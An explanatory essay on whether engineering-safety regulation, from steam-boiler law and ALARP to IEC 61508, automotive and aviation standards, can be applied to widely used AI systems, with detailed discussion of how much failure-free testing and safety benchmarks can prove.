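# Applying engineering-safety regulation to widely used AI systems

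## What is engineering-safety regulation, and what would it mean to apply it to AI?

Engineering-safety regulation is the body of laws, technical standards, inspections and liability rules that governments use to limit the harm manufactured products can do. It covers products such as aircraft, cars, medical devices, lifts, industrial machinery and pressure vessels. The rules for these products developed separately and differ in detail, but they make broadly similar demands. Manufacturers must work out how a product could hurt someone, reduce that danger to a level the law accepts, produce evidence that they have done so, and remain responsible for the product after selling it. Legislators have begun to make similar demands of artificial intelligence (AI), which is now built into many of these products and also reaches the public directly through chatbots and assistants. Engineers, lawyers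 and AI researchers disagree about how well these demands suit AI. Steam boilers, where much of this regulation began, show how it works for an ordinary dangerous product.

### Hazards and acceptable risk

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a boiler with a maximum allowable pressure of 10 bar to factories in Europe. The law that applies is the European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which engineers call the Pressure Equipment Directive.

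Safety work starts with hazards, which are potential sources of harm. A risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Steam under pressure is always a hazard, but the risk depends on things like the thickness of the shell and the number of people standing nearby. The directive requires the manufacturer to analyse both and design accordingly. For a boiler, the analysis covers internal pressure, corrosion, metal fatigue, overheating when the water runs low, and even earthquakes. The manufacturer must then, in this order, eliminate or reduce each hazard as far as is reasonably practicable, add protection such as a safety valve against whatever remains, and only then rely on warning the user. The analysis and the safety measures must cover the intended use, meaning the purpose and conditions that the manufacturer declares, as well as other conditions and misuse that it could reasonably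 foresee.

In British law, a safety measure is "reasonably practicable" unless the employer can show that the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it averts. The Court of Appeal set out this test in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). Risk specialists call the resulting level of risk ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five workers bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

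The ALARP test differs from ordinary cost–benefit analysis. If a new valve costs £1 million and would avert harm worth £600,000, an ordinary analysis rejects it. Under ALARP the employer may still have to fit it, because the duty lapses only when the cost exceeds the benefit by a wide margin, and the margin widens as the initial risk grows. HSE offers no formula for the margin. In most cases its inspectors skip the calculation and compare the employer's precautions with recognised good practice, which HSE settles in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. They return to first principles where a plant is complex or a technology is too new to have any good practice. ALARP does not mean zero risk, and HSE tells its staff to expect some accidents even where an employer has done everything the law requires.

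Other criteria set a numerical limit on risk. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life (recounted in Khlaaf and West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). For comparison, HSE puts a British worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident at work below 1 in 100,000. Both figures describe individual risk, one person's chance of dying in a year. Risk analysts separately measure societal risk, the probability of a single event that kills many people, and a technology can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

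### From the standard to the recall

Technical standards translate an acceptable level of risk into specific requirements, such as how thick a boiler's plate must be. The directive mostly states "essential safety requirements" in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A boiler that meets those standards is presumed to conform to the requirements they cover. The manufacturer may choose another design, but must then show that it meets the same requirements.

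The directive does give a few figures. For most ferritic steels, which are the ordinary structural steels, the stress in the wall may not exceed two-thirds of the yield limit (the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently) or five-twelfths of the tensile strength, whichever is lower. A steel that yields at 240 megapascals at working temperature and breaks at 410 at room temperature may therefore carry a stress of up to 160 megapascals. The finished vessel must then pass a proof test, normally with water, at no less than 1.43 times its maximum allowable pressure. The 10-bar boiler must hold at least 14.3 bar, or more if a second formula, which allows for temperature, gives a higher figure. In service, its safety devices must keep any momentary pressure surge below 11 bar.

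The next step is conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets the legal requirements. The assessment is stricter for more hazardous equipment. The directive sorts equipment into four categories, largely by pressure, size and contents. In category I the manufacturer tests the product, compiles the technical file and declares conformity on its own responsibility. One of the routes for category II adds unannounced visits by a notified body, which takes samples and checks them. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out such assessments. Most routes for categories III and IV also require a notified body to examine the design. Safety valves go into category IV by default, presumably because the safety of the other equipment depends on them. Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration, fixes the CE mark to the boiler and keeps the file for ten years.

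Regulation continues after a boiler is sold. Under market surveillance, authorities check products already on sale and can order correction, withdrawal or recall. A manufacturer that learns of a danger must report it at once. When an authority acts against a product, it must state whether the fault lies in the product or in the harmonised standard, so that a faulty standard can be corrected too. A member state can order the recall even of a boiler that meets every requirement if it still endangers people.

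Accident investigations inform safety regulation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, observe that its findings about automated driving may supply the basis for lawsuits. Liability law then determines who pays. Under negligence law, a manufacturer owes others reasonable care, but it may not learn whether a court considers its design reasonable until someone sues. Insurers respond to that uncertainty by setting conditions in advance. For example, a fire insurer may require sprinklers.

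### Rules, goals and the timing of approval

Regulators can write a safety requirement in two ways. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, while a goal-setting rule, which Borson and Xu call performance-based, specifies the result and lets the manufacturer choose the means. American aviation law contains both. One provision fixes the diameter of cables in the system that controls an aircraft's roll, and another requires the maker of an engine control system to minimise software errors by a method that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves. Inspectors can check a cable with a gauge, but a rule about cables is useless once manufacturers stop using them. A goal still applies when the technology changes, but people can disagree about whether a manufacturer has met it. HSE, whose whole system is based on goals, concedes that both employers and inspectors find this hard to judge.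 Operators of complex plant may have to set out their judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

In practice, regulators mix the two kinds. The European Union sets goals for boilers in law and supplies prescriptions through standards. The FAA pairs its broad rules with advisory documents that describe one acceptable way to comply.

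Regimes also differ in when the checking happens. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design, then the manufacturing process, then the individual aircraft. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the state relies on recalls and lawsuits to deal with problems they miss. In Europe, a national authority must approve each model before it can be sold. Approval before sale can stop a bad design before it hurts anyone, if examiners can find the fault by inspection. Self-certification gets products to market sooner, but it depends on somebody noticing the harm quickly and on a recall that reaches every unit.

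### How boilers became safer

This kind of regulation grew out of a long run of disasters. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. The institute's team ran experiments between 1831 and 1836, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water decomposed and the hydrogen exploded, and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. A more ordinary cause was low water. The pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so when the boat docked they stopped, the water level fell, and the fire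 weakened the exposed metal.

*Gently Down the Stream* (2002) describes how the U.S. Congress hesitated to interfere with private property. Its first attempt to regulate steamboat boilers, an act passed in 1838, went badly. The act excluded inspectors with an interest in making boilers, but it gave inspectors no criteria to apply, and their only income from the work was the $5 that boat owners paid them per visit. Inspections were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the law on explosions.

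Under the act the U.S. Congress passed in 1852, inspectors now worked for a federal service and had to test each boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, a margin close to the one in today's European directive. The act capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. A passenger steamer that failed to comply could not get its papers.

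Explosions fell sharply, from an average of about 8 per billion person-miles in 1848–1852 to 2.4 in 1853–1857, based on yearly figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues. But the average had been about 44 in 1825–1829, so most of the improvement came before any effective regulation, as builders found better materials and crews gained experience. Projecting the earlier trend forward, the economists estimate that without the act there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, compared with an actual 2.2. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with a projected rate of 3.7 and an actual rate of 2.2. The law's effect is harder to isolate because independent pumps, which kept feeding water to boilers at the dock, also spread just before 1852. Langlois and colleagues suspect that government research did more for safety than government rules. Still, the later act, which added a test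 to inspections, probably reduced explosions, while the earlier act's inspections had no measurable effect.

On land, insurers acted first. Factory owners in the 1850s often regarded explosions as "acts of God", according to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, a company history. The firm, founded in 1866 to inspect and insure boilers, wrote standards that HSB says soon became the specifications for their design and maintenance. The standards did not reach every boiler, and *The True Harnessing of Steam*, an account by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts more than 2,000 explosions in the 1880s, the society's first decade. Typical working pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. In March 1905 a boiler destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state endorsed a short set of boiler rules, and in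 1914 the society produced a 114-page national code. Some manufacturers protested, and one denounced the code as propaganda for state control of design. By the early 2000s, ASME reports, 49 American states and every Canadian province had written parts of it into law.

The regime had several advantages. Engineers knew that a boiler wall gives way when the load on it exceeds what the metal can bear. Pressure is a single quantity that anyone can read off a gauge, and testing a boiler well above its working pressure gives definite evidence about whether it can hold that working pressure. Inspectors could keep a boat off the river, and insurers had money at stake. Wide understanding of the theory mattered less. People were still arguing well into the 1840s about why boilers exploded, but a water test can expose a weak boiler whatever the inspector believes about hydrogen's role in explosions.

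### What it would mean for AI

An AI system is software that works out from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision, usually using patterns it has learned from data. Some AI systems do one narrow job. Borson and Xu mention IDx-DR, which checks eye images for diabetic eye disease and which American regulators cleared as a medical device. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. The same model may draft contracts in one product, write software in another and answer health questions in a third. Pervasive AI means AI used across most sectors and by much of the population, often through a few shared models.

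Governments can regulate the safety of widely used AI systems product by product. Borson and Xu expect this approach to predominate, with self-driving cars regulated as cars and diagnostic software as a medical device, because existing institutions are hard to change. Governments can also write a law specifically for AI, modelled on product law, as the European Union did with its AI Act. Under the Act, high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale and remain under surveillance afterwards, according to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025).

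Khlaaf and West, among others, argue that AI in safety-critical uses should have to meet established safety rules and risk thresholds like any other technology. Critics of this view argue that AI lacks features those rules rely on, such as a bounded intended use or calculable risk. For example, Fry argues that some AI presents deep uncertainty instead of calculable risk.

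## How much safety can testing prove?

Software has no equivalent of a boiler's pressure test. A program can answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks easier, and no single input is harder than all the rest. People who test software, including AI, therefore run many trials and count the failures. If they find none, they still have to work out how much that proves about the software's safety.

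### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, and that test trials are independent and resemble real use. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject values of p that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than 1% of the time, because a higher failure rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

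The figure is an upper limit, and the best guess is lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such limits, for example by adding up the risks of a machine's parts, makes the result even more pessimistic.

Good systems can also fail this test. If a regulator demands fewer than one failure in a million uses, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. A system twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of achieving this, and a system ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A system can still pass after one failure, but the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test has to be longer. Testers should therefore decide in advance how often they are willing to pass a bad system and reject a good one, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends for AI.

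A developer can put a chatbot through three million trials by running many copies at once. Judging the answers is harder, since a person who spent one minute on each would need about 28 working years. Developers often use another AI model as the judge, but a judge that misses half the failures doubles the limit to 6/n.

Cars need much longer tests. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the American road-death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just putting an upper limit on it, would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 8.8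 billion miles and 400 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to put a useful limit on the injury rate. Self-driving fleets now have far longer crash records, which they accumulated after going into service.

A death rate also leaves out things people care about. Phil Koopman (2025) argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, that acceptance of self-driving cars also depends on whether they drive negligently and whether they shift risk from one group to another. A fleet could match human drivers' overall death rate while killing fewer passengers and more pedestrians.

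### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets the most demanding targets. According to *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), the FAA expects each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion hours between failures. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one unit. Downer gives a figure of 114,000 years, which is only one billion hours, and a failure-free run of that length would support the claim with only 63% confidence.

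Butler and Finelli worked through the same problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

They then considered three ways around the problem. The first was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The second was to test faster than real time, which helps only when inputs normally arrive slowly.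 A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it needs about 16 months of testing, but a flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second. The third was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. The calculation then depends on the versions failing independently, and establishing that would take just as long.

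Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a level of reliability they can test or give up on proving the required reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. Their argument applies to extreme targets, though. They classed failure rates between one in a thousand hours and one in ten million hours as moderate reliability, and tests can provide useful evidence about much of that range.

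Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). On their assumptions, someone who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Anyone who wants to be confident about the next billion hours must therefore have very good reasons to trust the program before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini considered several possible sources of such reasons, including good engineering practice and mathematical models of the system's structure, and found that combining the evidence helps, but not enough to establish reliability at this level.

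### How airliners became reliable

Airliners seem to contradict this, because they turn out to be about as reliable as the FAA's assessments predict. Downer's explanation is that the assessments do not really work the way the paperwork describes. On paper, engineers test the components and use a mathematical model to combine the results. If each of two engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Downer argues that neither the tests nor the models can support such precise claims, since engineers can never be sure they have reproduced everything that matters about real flight.

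For example, the FAA checks jet engines by firing dead birds into them from a cannon at 200 knots. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, describes a dispute over the speed. Critics wanted 250 knots, the legal limit at low altitude. The FAA replied that the slower bird is the harder test, because each fan blade has to absorb a heavier slice of it. The Airline Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this. Such a dispute matters much more for showing that a failure will happen less than once in a billion hours than for building a decent engine, because at that level even a small chance of having tested the wrong thing outweighs the risk being measured.

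In Downer's account, regulators rely instead on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so a new airliner is similar enough to its predecessors for their service history to be good evidence about its safety. For example, electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers put them in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. The industry also studies its failures closely. Two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because stress had cracked the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. A lesson this specific stays useful only while the basic design stays the same.

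Concorde is Downer's main evidence that the method does not transfer to new designs. It had a new wing shape, new alloys and a much higher cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, compared with about 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period. One crashed, which Downer says makes Concorde about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for any exact ratio, because it is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one crash in 9,000 flights to one in two million. But this uncertainty supports Downer's broader point, since Concorde flew too little in 27 years for anyone to determine how safe it was.

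The stability of airliner designs is open to argument. Downer acknowledges research by Slayton and Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as a radical change. If the change was radical, the industry can absorb bigger changes than Downer's account suggests, although in this case it had decades of military experience to draw on.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft manufacturers, which is that their products are used far more often. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. A model used a billion times a day would pass three billion uses in three days. If none went wrong, and if someone would have noticed any failure, that would be enough to show a failure rate below one in a billion.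 In practice, many failures go unnoticed. A plane crash leaves wreckage and starts an investigation, but someone who gets bad advice about a medicine from a chatbot may never trace the harm back to it.

The bigger difficulty is that developers replace or update their models within months, and each change weakens the evidence from earlier use. Some of it carries over, because successive models often share much of their design and a developer can repeat all the old tests on the new one. But an aircraft manufacturer can usually say which parts have changed and argue that the rest will behave as before. That argument is harder to make for an AI model, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

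Even a small doubt about an update can outweigh a very good record. Suppose long use has shown that a model fails less than once in a billion uses. The developer then updates it, and there is a 1% chance that the update has introduced a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. The expected failure rate is now about one in a million, a thousand times higher. To rely on service history as aviation does, developers would have to keep one version in use for years, at least for dangerous applications, and go without the improvements in newer ones. Aircraft manufacturers accept such delays, but so far AI companies mostly have not.

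### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule also assumes that trials are independent. Tests of language models often don't meet this assumption because they repeat the same prompts or minor variations on them. For example, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports on 9,000 outputs from each model, all in response to the same 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been clean, the rule would give a limit of about 0.03% for those 90 prompts. For new prompts of the same kind, the limit would be closer to 3/90, or about 3%.

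Repeating prompts is still worthwhile because a language model generates text partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request nine times and comply the tenth. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that one small model gave unsafe answers about 7% of the time at ordinary settings, and that tests with only a few samples per prompt greatly underestimated the risk. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 7% of the time, three tries will all produce safe answers about 80% of the time.

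Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, can change after the test. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave one model the same prompt many times and saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. But in the study with 90 prompts, three models changed little with temperature and a fourth failed less often as it rose. So testers cannot test only at the highest temperature and assume that the model is safer at lower ones.

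Another assumption is that the test resembles real use. Suppose a self-driving car fails in 1 in 1,000 test runs in snow and 1 in 100,000 in other weather. If half the test runs take place in snow, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 2,000. For a customer who drives in snow on 2% of journeys, the rate is about 1 in 34,000, and for a customer who does so on 40% of journeys, it is about 1 in 2,500. Engineers can correct for this by re-weighting the results to match the expected conditions, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes techniques for doing so. The correction works if someone can list the conditions and estimate how common each one is. That is feasible for a car with a defined area of operation, but much harder for a general-purpose model, because users can ask it anything.

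In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, using several artificially generated sets of prompts. The estimates for the same model varied substantially between prompt sets. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way of comparing models under fixed conditions, and warn against reading them as estimates of how often models produce such answers in real use.

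Some users also look for failures deliberately. A weakness that random users would hit once in a trillion queries becomes an everyday problem if somebody finds it and posts instructions for triggering it online. This problem does not arise with boilers and seldom arises with aircraft software. Developers respond with red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave before release. But Eshra and colleagues point out that red teaming shows where a model fails without showing how often, because red teams don't use a fixed sample of prompts. If a red team finds nothing, it has shown only that any weaknesses were too hard for it to find with the time and tools it had.

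### Getting more from fewer trials

Some newer methods estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer trials. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model's actual answer was harmless. They then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous prompts in a small sample to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, their forecasts for the worst prompt underestimated the danger about a third of the time.

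This is useful progress, but the forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times the sample size. A forecast from a thousand prompts would cover about a million queries, while popular models handle billions a day. The method also assumes that real users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and the misuse experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

Other methods make the rare event more common and then correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create an unsafe version of a model, sample its answers, and re-weight them according to how likely the original model was to give each one. Eshra and colleagues worked in stages. To estimate a one-in-10,000 event, a tester could find the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate more prompts like those, and repeat until four rounds of selection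 had narrowed the set to the worst one in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 trials, although they tested the approach on wasteful answers, not dangerous ones.

Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a guaranteed minimum for the probability that a model will answer a particular prompt harmfully. They search for harmful answers the model could give and add up their probabilities. Any harmful answers they miss could only make the true probability higher. The method can therefore prove that a model is too dangerous on that prompt, but a low total does not prove that it is safe.

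### What AI safety benchmarks show

Much of the published evidence on AI safety comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. According to Jones and colleagues, the sets used to evaluate language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 1,000 independent questions would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion similar uses.

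Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with practice in safety engineering. They found that 81% test only for known types of problem with prepared triggers, such as fixed lists of prompts that have previously got past a model's safeguards. They also found that 68% test a single exchange, although many people use AI in long conversations, and that 89% use a fixed dataset, which a developer can end up training for, deliberately or not. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

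Most benchmarks measure neither the probability nor the severity of harm well. Yu and colleagues found that 79% mainly report the share of answers that passed or failed. That share depends on which questions the designers chose, so it is not the probability that a user will come to harm. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish minor harms from serious ones, and only 14 of those justify the scale they use. The definition of failure can also change how models compare. In the study with 90 prompts, the broader definitions counted gibberish as well as harmful answers, and the ratios between the models' failure rates changed with the definition.

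A model's failure rate doesn't show how much harm it could cause across all its users. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark to estimate this for American teenagers who discuss their mental health with a chatbot. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times greater, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate is not a count of teenagers harmed, and it depends on rough assumptions about usage and on an AI judge that agreed with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30 responses.

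Benchmarks still have uses. A failure is evidence of a problem, and a developer can rerun the same questions after each update to see whether anything got worse. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the failure rate on a benchmark as a minimum for the rate in real use, and adding a safety margin for everything the test did not cover. Engineers can choose a margin for a boiler because they know how steel behaves under load, but nobody yet knows whether the right margin for a language model is a factor of two or a factor of a thousand.

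## Can existing safety standards accommodate machine learning?

Testing alone cannot show that software meets the strictest safety targets, so safety standards also govern how people develop it. The most influential is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (second edition, 2010). It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Carmakers, railways and chemical plants use their own versions of it. The standard's methods assume that engineers write down what a system should do and then write a program that does it. In machine learning, developers instead run a program that adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match a set of examples.

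### How IEC 61508 works

Engineers begin with a hazard and work out how reliable the protection against it must be. Suppose a boiler's water supply fails once every ten years, and the boiler will then explode unless something shuts off the burner. If the owner can accept no more than one explosion in 20,000 years, an automatic shut-off may fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies. The shut-off is a safety function, and this target puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 3, on a scale from 1 to 4 where higher levels require greater reliability. The target limits failures per demand for a function that acts no more than once a year, and failures per hour for one that acts more often or continuously.

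| SIL | Chance of failure per demand | Failure-free trials needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
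| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The two columns on testing, which are not part of the standard, apply the 3/n rule to the least demanding figure in each band. Testing can demonstrate even SIL 4 for a function that seldom acts, provided the trials resemble real emergencies, but demonstrating it for a function that works continuously would take about 34,000 years on one unit.

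Engineers can calculate how often hardware will fail from data on its components. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying, designing or coding it, and the same conditions trigger the same failure every time. Engineers call such failures systematic. IEC 61508 requires suitable development methods for software instead of a calculated failure rate, and its recommendations get stronger as the SIL rises. Developers should be able to trace each requirement to the code and each piece of code to a requirement. From SIL 2 upwards the standard highly recommends tests that execute every statement in the program, and from SIL 3 every branch. Developers must justify leaving out a highly recommended method. These recommendations are based more on engineers' experience than on measurements of how much each method reduces failures.

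### Where machine learning does not fit

The first difficulty is the specification. A developer can write "detect every person within 30 metres", but nobody can write out which patterns of pixels show a person. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), argues that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably program the system without AI. The training examples therefore act as the specification, and any gaps or mistakes in them become part of it.

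Engineers cannot trace a requirement to the part of a neural network that implements it, because no individual parameter corresponds to a requirement. Measuring test coverage, the share of the code that tests run, also becomes pointless. In an ordinary program, the instruction "if the water is below this mark, shut off the burner" has a branch that runs only when the water is low, so if no test simulates low water, a coverage tool will show that the branch never ran. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every input, just with different numbers. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, as the aerospace engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

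In principle, the failures of a fixed model are as systematic as those of any other software. But nobody can describe in advance the inputs that cause them, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat them as random. The usual methods for random failures don't transfer well, though, because they trace a system's failure to a component, such as a valve that sticks, and engineers cannot trace a large model's failure to particular parameters.

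IEC 61508 has very little on AI. A table of software design techniques includes the use of AI to correct faults, which the standard advises against at SILs 2 to 4 and neither recommends nor discourages at SIL 1. That entry concerns software that responds to faults in a running system, and it predates modern machine learning. It does not prohibit using a neural network to perform a safety function, but a developer who does so cannot meaningfully follow many of the recommended methods and will need a different argument for the network's safety. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, gives the same advice and adds that engineers have not yet agreed on good practice for AI.

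### New standards for cars and other products

The car industry has gone furthest in filling the gap. Its version of IEC 61508 is ISO 26262, which covers harm from malfunctions. But suppose a low sun dazzles a car's camera and the software misses a pedestrian. The camera and the computer have both worked as designed, so there is no malfunction. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2022, covers this kind of harm. In the standard's terms, the camera's weakness in glare is a "functional insufficiency" and the low sun is a "triggering condition". Manufacturers must search for such combinations, improve the system or restrict its use, and then argue that the risk from conditions they haven't discovered is acceptably low, though the limits of testing apply to that argument too.

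ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on the AI itself, including its training data, testing and monitoring in service. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains how the standards fit together. ISO 26262 still governs the vehicle function as a whole and every part that is not an AI model, while ISO/PAS 8800 governs the model. In conventional development, engineers normally expect to fix a component that can't meet a safety requirement. If an AI model can't meet one, they instead change the system around it, for example by adding another sensor or narrowing the conditions in which the car may use the function.

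Other industries have less to work with. ISO and the IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469) in 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance but contains no requirements for products. Its successor, TS 22440, is still in development and will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

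Two further approaches rely on safety cases. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls. Developers must address each one in their safety case or explain why it does not apply. They must also choose measurements that would reveal wrong assumptions in the safety case once vehicles are on the road. AMLAS, a free method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, takes developers through the safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages, from defining its role in the wider system to deploying it. At the data stage, for instance, developers argue that the training data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

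Both approaches make developers expose their reasoning to criticism, which is useful when nobody agrees on the right methods, but neither specifies how much evidence is enough. A safety case can address every item on a list and still rest on a weak argument, so much depends on the reviewer.

### Aviation starts with minor functions

Aviation software is graded from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Since 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, called ED-324 or ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. In August 2025 the two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE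 International and EUROCAE, 2025). It is still a draft, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026.

In the United States, the FAA has meanwhile proceeded project by project. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on how to certify a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so its developers could presumably check each output against a correct answer. The project shows that a neural network can fit existing aviation rules, but it is weaker evidence for tasks such as recognising obstacles, where no such algorithm exists.

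The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance, then proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance for comment that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human user present.

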